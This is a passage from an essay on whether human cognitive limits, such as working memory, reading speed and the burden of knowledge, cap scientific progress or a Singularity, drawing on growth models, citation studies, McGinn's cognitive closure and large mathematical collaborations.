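The answer depends heavily on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement, and they admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and the last doubling added about a million times as many transistors to a given area as the first. It took eighteen times as many researchers, so each of them added far more transistors than their predecessors had. But percentages are the right measure for the Singularity, because it requires the growth rate to rise.

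The burden of knowledge is only one possible cause of the decline. Researchers may have found the easy ideas first. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on defending their market position, or governments too little on basic research. The size of the decline also depends on how research is measured. Productivity in cancer research halves in 12 years if one counts trials, but in 116 if one counts publications. The figure for national research effort includes spending on software, music, books and films, and it probably misses many people who invented things in workshops and on farms in the 1930s, because nobody called their work research. Both errors would exaggerate the rise in effort, and so the fall in productivity.

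Of the two causes, only the burden of knowledge comes from human limits. If the easy ideas are gone, a superhuman mind won't find them either. In Jones's model, however, both causes affect growth in much the same way, so growth figures alone can't separate them. The changes in inventors' careers suggest that the burden accounts for some of the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

### Too much to read

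A growing literature may also slow down people who have already reached the frontier. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word paper takes twenty minutes to read. Someone who reads for 2,000 hours a year would need about two months to read a year's output from a field that publishes 1,000 papers annually, and nearly seventeen years if the field publishes 100,000.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. A really new idea is hard to place, so fewer people publish, read or cite it. New ideas also compete with one another. In a small field, a good paper can gain readers gradually as people find it in other papers' references, but in a large field, many newer papers appear before this can happen.

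They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The ranking of the fifty most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. Across fields, the correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. Even experienced scholars cited the famous papers more when many others were publishing.

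Large fields also tend to be old, and a field might settle on a few classics because it has matured. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond that of time, but they say in their *Supplementary Information* that they can't rule out maturity as the explanation. Concentrated citations don't prove slow progress either, since researchers may keep citing the same papers because those papers are right. Chu and Evans also report more direct evidence, that the share of papers that change a field's direction falls from 49% when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year to 13% when it publishes 100,000. But this finding relies on a type of index that has since been disputed.

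### Are new papers less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. A disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing what came before. The CD index measures this over, say, the five years after publication:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

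F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If F is 6 and B and R are 2 each, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. The highest possible value is 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a paper with no recorded references scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are then zero. In a random sample of such papers and patents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents had references that the database had missed. Entries with no recorded references became relatively rarer over time, which lowered the average score. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and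 shrank considerably for patents. A bug in the plotting software had hidden almost a million of the papers with perfect scores from the original charts. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references, and got nearly the same decline.

Park and his two co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that their critics' data were worse than their own. The critics' dataset had three times as many works without references, and a fifth of it consisted of editorials, obituaries, reviews and other items that rarely have references. All three then helped compile *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, most of which found a decline. According to the inventory, a significant decline remains even in the critics' own regression.

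Its compilers are a party to the dispute, and many of the 105 studies apply similar indices to the same few databases, so they could share a flaw. Studies that don't use citations are more informative. One analysed the wording of US patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that disruptiveness also declined in car models, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. An overload of scientific literature can't explain those declines, so disruptiveness may commonly fall as a tradition matures. But AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and a study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 found no trend distinguishable from noise after controlling for other changes.

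The evidence for a decline is therefore better for patents than for papers. Even if papers have become less disruptive on average, the number of breakthroughs may not have fallen. One study that Wu and colleagues list, covering 41 million papers, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Many more researchers were producing about as many breakthroughs as before, much as Bloom and colleagues found for economic growth.

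### Growth before and after the 1960s

All of this evidence comes from roughly the last century. Over a much longer period, discovery sped up enormously, and better brains can't have been the main reason. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, an economics paper, points out that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and made very little technological progress for nearly all of that time. Even on the most cautious view, that modern brains are 40,000 years old, people with brains like ours invented very little for tens of thousands of years.

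Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributes the change to the number of people. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population produces more inventions for everyone. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, so population rose with technology. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast, and population will then grow at twice the rate. Historical estimates roughly fit this pattern until the 1960s.

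| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The early figures are rough estimates from archaeology, and the first is for *Homo erectus*, an earlier species, so biological evolution may explain some of the early speed-up. But Kremer got almost the same result using only data from after 200 BC, a period when brains hardly changed. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year.

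He also used a natural experiment that began around the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area, and so probably by initial population. The Old World ranked first, and on Flinders Island everyone had died out. The odds of this order arising by chance are 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and larger land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate. Tasmania is still striking because its few thousand inhabitants, who had the same brains as everyone else, lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools.

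If population had continued on this curve, it would have become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated the date, presumably as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen since, because people became richer and had fewer children, not because of the limits of the brain. Better technology no longer led to faster population growth, which ended the feedback that had driven the acceleration.

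In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) doubts that technology is accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less progress than she did, most of it in computing. He adds that even if progress had accelerated, extending the curve to a Singularity would be naive.

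Any such list depends on what one includes, and his stops in 2008, long before today's AI. But US growth figures support his main point, since income per person has grown at a fairly steady or even declining rate since 1870. His experience also fits Kremer's account, because he has spent nearly all his adult life in the period after population growth peaked.

### What better brains would change

A single equation can describe both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. Kremer uses a version of it that he takes from Charles Jones:

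dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L the number of researchers and δ the output of one researcher. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they help one another enough. φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ideas are gone or newcomers have too much to learn.

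Reading speed, working memory and career length all affect δ, the productivity of research. The burden of knowledge grows with A, the stock of existing knowledge, so it also lowers φ, which measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discoveries.

Suppose φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

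g = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g, so

g = λn / (1−φ)

δ has disappeared. If every researcher suddenly became twice as productive, growth would double at first. But A would then rise faster than before, pushing the growth rate back down to where it started. The world would end up with a permanently larger stock of ideas that grew no faster than before.

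If λ is 1, doubling δ has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year, so it doubles about every 16 years. At that rate, making researchers twice as productive would put the country about 16 years ahead of where it would otherwise be, and making them ten times as productive would put it about 54 years ahead, but neither would change the long-run rate of progress.

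The result is different if more ideas lead to more researchers. Suppose L grows in proportion to A, and choose units in which the two are equal. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ A^(λ+φ)

If λ+φ is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If the sum is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising and A becomes infinite in a finite time. Take λ+φ = 1.5, with A starting at 1 and growing at 2% a year, so δ is 0.02. The solution is

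A = 1 / (1 − t/100)²

which becomes infinite after 100 years.

| Years | A with feedback | Growth rate at that moment | A at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 2.7 |
| 90 | 100 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% | 7.2 |

For most of this century the curve looks like ordinary growth. The productivity of researchers, δ, determines the date of the explosion. Doubling it would bring the date forward to year 50, and cutting it to a tenth would push the date back to year 1,000. Whether the explosion happens at all depends only on λ+φ.

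Estimates of that sum vary widely. Kremer combines the long history of population with modern growth rates and gets λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, a total of 1.6. The figures from Bloom and colleagues for the US economy imply a φ of about −2.4 if λ is 1, for a total of −1.4, so growth would slow even if the number of researchers kept pace with ideas. Their figures for computer chips imply a total of 1.8. Part of the gap between Kremer's total and the one for the US economy comes from what counts as research. Kremer compares modern growth with a population increasing by 1% a year, while Bloom and colleagues compare it with research effort increasing by 4.3%. Because the second input grew faster, it implies a larger increase in how hard ideas are to find.

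Even if φ were −2.4, the pessimistic estimate, and the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would keep slowing but would have no ceiling. Starting from growth of 1.5% a year, technology would take about 190 years to double and nearly 2,000 more to double again. If L could again grow with A, for instance because machines did the research, the value of λ+φ would matter a great deal.

The equation leaves out much that could change these results. No real quantity becomes infinite, so energy, materials or the time experiments take must eventually make growth level off. The exponents may change as technology advances, and treating all ideas as a single stock ignores the differences between fields such as computer chips and corn. The equation also includes no delay for training researchers or putting their discoveries to use. The most serious problem for the question of human limits is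 its assumption that more people or more time can always substitute for mental capacity. That would be wrong for any problem that is too big for one person's working memory and that nobody can break into parts.

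## Can tools and notation make up for a limited brain?

Few people can multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but most schoolchildren can do it on paper, because they can write down the intermediate results instead of remembering them. If people could treat every problem this way, a small working memory would slow science down but never stop it.

### Long multiplication

The school method for multiplying 347 by 286 produces one row for each digit of 286. The first row is 347 × 6 = 2,082. Near the end of the second row, someone working mentally has to remember twelve digits: 347, the 8 and the 2 of the multiplier, the whole first row, the two digits of the second row found so far, and a carried 3. Most people can repeat about eight digits when they aren't doing arithmetic at the same time.

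On paper, the same person looks at the 7 and the 6, recalls that 7 × 6 is 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. Next, 4 × 6 plus the carried 4 makes 28, so they write the 8 and carry the 2. No step involves more than about four items, and the columns show what to do next. The three rows come to 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400, which the person adds in more small steps to get 99,242.

Multiplying longer numbers on paper takes more time, but it doesn't require holding more in memory at once. Two three-digit numbers need 9 small multiplications, two 30-digit numbers need 900, and two 300-digit numbers need 90,000. At five seconds each, including the additions, that comes to 45 seconds, 75 minutes and 125 hours. Long calculations also need checking, because someone who slips once in a thousand steps will make about 90 mistakes in the 300-digit calculation.

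In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) listed four kinds of aid: physical artifacts, language (including symbols), methods, and the training to use the other three. Multiplication takes all four, so paper isn't enough on its own. The column method fails for CCCXLVII times CCLXXXVI, for example, because the position of a Roman numeral doesn't show whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds. Engelbart thought that people can take only small mental steps, and that they solve large problems by using these aids to break the problems into small enough steps.

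### A clerk with unlimited paper

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing asked what a clerk could calculate with a pencil and squared paper. He assumed that the clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once and has only a limited number of states of mind. The clerk can stop halfway and leave a note on how to continue, so the plan of the work can also be on paper. Turing then replaced the clerk with an imaginary machine that has a finite list of rules and an endless tape. He proved that one such machine, with the right instructions on its tape, can do any computation that any other can. Computer scientists generally accept that these machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure.

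A person with enough time and paper can follow any step-by-step procedure that a machine can. If such a procedure can solve a problem, limited working memory doesn't prevent a person from solving it, because they can write down all its parts and deal with a few at a time. Turing proved that no such procedure exists for some problems, but electronic computers can't solve them either, so those problems give machines no advantage over people.

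The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, if an explanation needs more speed or memory than a brain has, machines can supply it. If people couldn't understand something even with that help, Deutsch argues, the world would not be explicable, and he regards that idea as little better than belief in the supernatural.

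Turing's proof doesn't establish Deutsch's claim, which is about inventing new explanations. A clerk who worked through a Go program by hand could beat a champion without knowing that Go is a game, so a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding the result. The clerk also needs someone to write the program, and nobody has a proof about invention comparable to Turing's proof about computation.

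### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people can never explain how the brain produces consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that the way a mind is built can prevent it from ever grasping certain truths, which he calls cognitive closure. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, however long they live. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could never think of an atom, so it might wonder why ice melts but could never work out the reason.

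He believes people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness.
2. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not how these depend on the brain.
3. The senses show the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property would make it clear why the brain is conscious.
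4. When people reason from what they observe, they arrive at concepts of the same general kind. They get the idea of a molecule, for instance, by imagining a very small object.
5. So neither introspection nor the study of the brain can lead people to P.

He adds that a full theory would have to cover bats, which find their way by echo. To understand that theory, people would have to grasp what a bat experiences, which they can't. Even a theory that worked for human beings would therefore be incomplete.

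The limit McGinn describes lies in how people form concepts, not in slow reading or a small working memory. He writes that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be just as stuck if they formed their concepts in the same way. He also rejects the idea, close to what Deutsch later claimed, that a rational mind can extend its reason to every concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the predicament in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a piece for the London Review of Books, suggesting that people may be "smart in the wrong way".

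The fourth step is the weakest. McGinn accepts that people's mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, and physicists routinely combine such concepts with observation. He also examines introspection and brain research separately, which leaves open whether researchers could reach P by combining people's reports of their experiences with measurements of their brains.

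Even if McGinn is right, his argument has little bearing on a Singularity. It would matter only if building better minds required a theory of consciousness, and programmers built machines that beat every chess grandmaster without one. McGinn also says he would not be surprised if no possible mind could explain how brains produce consciousness, in which case a superhuman machine couldn't either.

### Knowing without picturing

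Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply in *The end of science?* that McGinn and other pessimists confuse representational access with imaginative understanding. People have representational access to part of the world if they can form an accurate theory of it, but they may still lack imaginative understanding, meaning that they can't grasp the theory intuitively.

One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but people can work out how many corners and edges it has. Moving a square at right angles to its surface produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start of the move and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. It also has 12 edges at the start and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces another edge as it moves, so the tesseract has 32 edges.

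Physicists are in a similar position with quantum mechanics. They use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on it, said that nobody understood it. Boudry and colleagues ask whether this counts as cognitive closure. If it does, closure doesn't prevent successful science. If it doesn't, feeling baffled by consciousness is weak evidence of closure, since physicists were baffled too and still found the theory.

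This is a good reply to arguments from bafflement, and McGinn does rely on bafflement at times. But it doesn't answer his 1989 argument that people can't form the concept of P, which would be a failure of representation as well as imagination.

The distinction is more useful against the Russian superintelligence preprint's claim that development will stop once nobody can interpret what AI produces. Quantum physicists can't picture their theory, but they have been able to pose new questions about it for a century because it predicts what their instruments will show. In an essay for The Conversation, Boudry gives a contrasting example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a giant computer calculates that the answer to the ultimate question is 42. Nobody can use that answer, because nothing connects it to anything they could observe. People may need only a connection to observation,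 not a full intuitive grasp, to keep research going.

Imaginative understanding can also improve. Newton explained how planets stay in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Two centuries later, Ernest Rutherford used the solar system as a model for the atom, so one analogy became the basis for another. Rutherford's model was wrong in important ways, but it helped physicists reach a better one. Physicists with years of practice can often sense that a result in quantum mechanics is wrong before they calculate it. Boudry and colleagues also point out that a moving Earth once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. That comparison is less convincing, because people may have stopped being surprised by the Earth's motion without understanding it any better.

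Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits from soft ones. Pessimists picture science running into a wall, whereas Boudry and colleagues expect something more like a swamp, where each step takes more effort but no particular step is impossible. The fall in research productivity over the past century looks more like a swamp. But if returns diminish fast enough, they cap progress as well as slow it. If each generation makes half as much progress as the one before, for instance, any goal that is far enough away will stay out of reach forever.

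### Who has to prove what?

Everything McGinn says about minds applies to what Boudry and colleagues call bare brains. People can photograph ultraviolet light even though they can't see it. Scientists can't keep the whole climate in mind, but they can write equations for its parts and have a computer solve them. Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine such aids, including help from other people, without end. They therefore demand that anyone who calls a problem permanently insoluble show that no possible combination of aids, present or future, would bring people closer to solving it.

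The number of combinations grows quickly, and twenty aids already allow more than a million. But even an infinite number of combinations need not include one that works, just as adding even numbers together gives infinitely many totals but never an odd one. Similarly, Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, thinks people can use aids to form infinitely many representations of the world, but that some representations aliens might use could still be beyond them. He thinks this need not put any part of the world out of reach, because people may be able to represent the same thing in another way.

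Boudry and colleagues support their optimism by comparing other animals to adding machines, which can do only one kind of task, and people to Turing's universal computer. But Turing proved that his machine was universal, and nobody has proved the same of human understanding.

McGinn has said that human intelligence will never solve the problem of consciousness, so it is fair to ask him for a strong argument. He can't be expected to examine every possible aid, because nobody can list future inventions. Mathematicians can prove that even numbers never add up to an odd number by showing that all such sums are divisible by two, without checking each sum. McGinn's argument has the same form. He could say that whatever instruments people invent, they will still have to form their concepts of the brain from what they perceive, even if what they perceive is a reading on a screen. He has tried to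 meet the burden of proof, and the question is whether his premise about concepts is true.

Optimists who say that people can understand everything also bear a burden of proof. Deutsch accepts it, but Boudry and colleagues don't need to, because they concede that science might end one day and argue only that predictions of its end are premature. To support this, they imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded from people's senses and habits that such creatures could never discover curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, though human biology has hardly changed since.

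The story shows that it is risky to infer a species' prospects from its brains alone. It doesn't show that people will solve everything, because the record includes only the problems that people have recognised. Boudry admits in his essay that there may be other truths that nobody will ever think to ask about. He also repeats a point by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a dog can't even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, while people do understand the questions they supposedly can't answer. McGinn had already described how a mind could understand a question it can't answer. The mind he imagined can ask why ice melts, but it can't find the answer because it lacks the concept of an atom.

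The burden of proof is on anyone who claims that human limits make a Singularity impossible. They would need an argument like McGinn's, but about designing better minds rather than about consciousness, and McGinn doesn't provide one. Without such an argument, a barrier is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

### Back through the same eyes

Universality doesn't guarantee speed. Someone who carried out one simple step a second for a forty-year career, at 2,000 hours a year, would complete 288 million steps. A processor that does a billion steps a second would complete as many in less than a third of a second. An hour of its work would take the person 12,500 careers, so someone with a pencil could solve a problem that size only in principle.

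The obvious remedy is to let machines do the reasoning steps. Riegler (1998), in another paper called *The end of science*, describes computer models as "externalized deductions" that are not limited by people's slowness or short-term memory. He regards science as a way of organising experience to make predictions, and expects computing to let science continue past the limits of human reasoning.

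But to use the results, people still have to take them in with the same eyes and working memory as before. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 25,000 years to read a terabyte of simulation output, so someone, or some program, has to reduce it to a graph or a few numbers. How much this matters depends on what people want to know. A chemist checking whether a molecule binds to a virus needs only a number. A biologist trying to understand how thirty causes interact in a cell faces 435 possible pairs, before counting groups of three. A computer can easily store the list, but reading it won't tell the biologist how the whole system behaves.

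Objecting to Deutsch, a commenter in an online discussion wrote that people may in theory be able to build causal models of any complexity, but without aids they manage only rather simple ones. A stroke had damaged the commenter's working memory. They could still handle simple problems but lost track as soon as a problem had a second layer. About two weeks into recovery, they reinvented the idea of writing lists and suddenly felt far more intelligent.

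This is one person's recollection, but it supports both sides. A list made up for a good deal of lost memory, as we would expect from the multiplication example. But the loss itself was severe. The commenter concluded that a mind with much more working memory than ours might be superhuman for practical purposes, even if people could in principle do everything it could.

Philosophers disagree about whether a written record is a tool or part of the mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that notebooks, maps and computer files can literally be parts of a person's mind. If they are right, human memory has no fixed size and has been growing since the invention of writing. But people can still take in what a notebook contains only as fast as they can read it, so the disagreement doesn't affect arguments about the pace of research.

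### Hours of plotting, seconds of insight

Tools may still speed research up a great deal if researchers spend most of their time on work that doesn't require insight. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reports that he found no study of how scientists and engineers spend their working hours, so he tried to record his own in the spring and summer of 1957. He settled for less detail after keeping records became his main activity.

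He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the relationship at once. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two had measured the noise in the same way. He needed several hours to make the results comparable and a few seconds to get his answer. He was also embarrassed by how often he chose problems by whether the clerical work was manageable, not by whether he could solve them.

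Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", much as Zheng and Meister would six decades later, but his record suggests that clerical work held him up more than low throughput did. A machine that did the clerical work, which took 85% of his time, ten times faster than he could would have made him 4.3 times as fast overall. Even a machine that did it instantly would have made him only 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15% would have taken as long as before.

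If every researcher gained that much, their productivity would be 6.7 times as high. On the growth figures in the previous section, that would put the United States about 44 years ahead of where it would otherwise be, without changing its long-run rate of progress. The gain might be larger, because people could take on problems they had avoided, or smaller, because Licklider studied only himself and warned that he might not be typical.

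Computers now do in seconds most of the plotting and converting that took Licklider hours. Yet research productivity kept falling over the decades as computers took over this work, so any gain was too small to offset the growing difficulty of research. Researchers may also have filled the time they saved with new chores, such as cleaning much larger data sets. Nobody knows how far the share of time spent on such work has fallen from Licklider's 85%.

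Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking one day, and cited an estimate that they would be doing much of the military's problem-solving alone by 1980. In the meantime, people would set the goals and judge the results. He allowed about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

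### Tools for making tools

Engelbart's plan went further, because he wanted to use better tools to make better tools. He doubted that a person's effectiveness was "intelligence limited" and thought people could raise it enormously by improving their equipment, symbols, methods and training together. He advised researchers to go for the quickest gains first, then use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He therefore proposed starting with computer programming, because programmers who worked faster could build the next set of tools sooner.

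Engelbart also expected one improvement to lead to others. His example is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that can copy passages from earlier drafts. At first it would save some retyping. He expected writers would then begin to put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards, which would let them follow more complicated trains of thought, keep more elaborate files and develop working methods that had been impractical before.

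Whether this could lead to runaway growth depends on how much of the work stays at human speed. Suppose a team needs ten years to build its first set of improved tools, and each new set doubles the speed of the work that tools can help with. The table compares a case where tools speed up all the work with one where 15% of the original work, Licklider's figure for actual thinking, always takes the same time.

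| Round of improvement | Years, if tools speed up all the work | Years, if 1.5 years of thinking remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| First 100 rounds together | 20 | 167 |

In the first case, the team would complete any number of rounds within twenty years, an explosion like the one in Kremer's equation. In the second, the rounds would get shorter until each took about a year and a half. Progress would then be nearly seven times as fast as at the start, but it would no longer accelerate.

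Both cases in the table favor the tools, because they assume that each new doubling is as easy to find as the last. Engineers have for decades designed computer chips on computers built from earlier chips, yet each doubling in chip density has needed more researchers than the one before. Better tools have not yet produced runaway growth, either because people still do too much of the work or because the problems get harder as fast as the tools improve. If the obstacle is the thinking that people still have to do, faster tools for the clerical work won't help, and the 1.5 years will shrink only if more people share the thinking, brains get faster or machines take it over.

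## Can groups do what no single mind can?

How far groups can get past the limits of one brain depends largely on whether research is more like marking exam scripts or writing a novel. Ten examiners can mark a thousand scripts in about a tenth of the time that one examiner needs, but ten novelists can't speed up a good novel that much, because every chapter depends on the others.

### Dividing, searching and checking

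A group can solve a problem that is too big for any of its members if the problem divides into parts that interact in only a few ways. Suppose the biologist's thirty interacting causes, with their 435 possible pairs, fall into six clusters of five, and each cluster affects the rest only through one output, such as the amount of a certain protein. A specialist in one cluster then has 10 pairs to understand, and the person who puts the clusters together has 15. The total falls to 75, and nobody has to understand more than 15. But if any cause can affect any other, all 435 pairs remain, and specialists who each study one cluster will miss most of them.

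People can also search in parallel, each trying to solve the whole problem. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of finding the answer this year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 people it is over 99%. Parallel search makes rare insights more common, but it can't produce one that is out of everyone's reach. It also works less well if everyone learned the same methods and looks in the same places.

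*Human Computation and Convergence* (Michelucci, 2016) describes two searches by members of the public. In stardust@home, 30,000 volunteers went through millions of microscope images looking for comet dust tracks, and found seven particles that had probably come from outside the solar system. In Foldit, a game about the shapes of proteins, thousands of players submit solutions, but only the very best beat those produced by machines. More players make an exceptional solution more likely, though with diminishing returns. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand players will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million only about 4.9.

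Groups also catch mistakes. If a reader misses a certain error one time in five, three independent readers will all miss it only one time in 125. But if the error rests on a false assumption that all the readers share, they will all miss it, however many of them there are.

### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people, including the mathematician Terence Tao, combined all of these methods in a project that began in September 2024.

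The project studied operations, which are rules that combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. A law is an equation that holds for all inputs, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means order doesn't matter. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The participants wanted to know, for each law, whether every operation that obeys it also obeys each of the others. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

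One counterexample is enough to answer no, but answering yes requires a proof that none exists. Averaging two numbers satisfies the law above, since their order makes no difference. But averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, whereas averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. So the result of an operation can depend on grouping even when it doesn't depend on order.

Most of the answers followed logically from others. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C, so nobody has to prove it separately. About 8.2 million of the answers are yes, but the participants had to prove only 10,657 of them directly. For the answers that are no, a computer tried all 4.3 billion operations on two, three or four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. 524 of these operations were enough to answer 13.6 million questions. With five elements there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations,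 far too many to try, so people had to think of better ways to construct examples. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs and counterexamples, also answered many questions. No standard technique worked on about two dozen questions. The hardest took several months, and its final proof, written by several contributors, was more than 4,000 lines long.

Organisers posted tasks online for volunteers to claim, and software kept two people from claiming the same one. A volunteer could apply one technique to a few questions without understanding the others' work. Some volunteers had no graduate training in mathematics. In earlier online collaborations, moderators had reviewed and combined everyone's contributions, but they couldn't have handled 22 million statements from people who mostly didn't know one another.

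The participants solved this problem by writing every proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether the proof came from a professor, a stranger or another program. To build on a result, participants had to understand its statement but not its proof. The checking mattered because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors.

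People still had to make sure that each statement meant what they intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They also had to trust some software that Lean doesn't check, including the program that works out all 22 million answers from the roughly 600,000 that Lean verified. The large language models available to the public at the time played a small part. They mainly helped to write code, though ChatGPT once made a guess that settled every question about what one law implies.

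The participants finished in April 2025. Bolan and colleagues attribute their success partly to the choice of problem, which had millions of separate pieces of varying difficulty and required little advanced mathematics. Most research problems don't have these features.

### The cost of keeping up

A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Five people make 10 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Since people read at 28 to 45 bits per second and type at 10, someone reading full-time can keep up with only three or four people writing full-time.

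Suppose that everyone in a group reads everything the others write, at 40 bits per second, and spends a share w of their time writing. The others write 10w(n−1) bits per second on average, and each person has time to read 40(1−w). Setting these equal gives

w = 4 / (n+3)

| People | Pairs | Share of time each can spend writing | Group's total output (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
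| 5 | 10 | 50% | 25 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 7.5% | 38 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.8% | 40 |

However large such a group becomes, its members together can never write more than four times as much as one person working alone.

Large organisations get round this limit by summarising. In an organisation with 4,096 researchers writing reports full time, a coordinator might read the reports of four researchers and write one summary. Another coordinator would read four of those summaries and write one, and so on. At the sixth level, one person would read 40 of the 40,960 bits per second that the researchers write, or about one part in a thousand. Every coordinator has to guess what will matter to someone else. If an odd result in one laboratory makes sense only alongside an odd result in another, both may be left out of the summaries before anyone sees them together.

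Sharing only the conclusion loses less in mathematics than in most subjects. A 4,000-line proof can establish that the answer to a question is "no", and people can rely on that answer without reading the proof. But a biologist who reads only the conclusion of an experiment may miss the one condition that made it work. Even in algebra, a bare answer leaves out ideas that could be useful elsewhere. Bolan and colleagues suspect that they missed some more interesting and instructive proofs by using automated provers early on.

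### Large teams and small ones

Researchers increasingly accept these costs, partly because the burden of knowledge forces them to specialise. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in the mid-1950s and 3.5 in 2000. In mathematics, which needs no expensive laboratories, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, solo authors were more likely than teams to write the most cited papers, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least a thousand citations.

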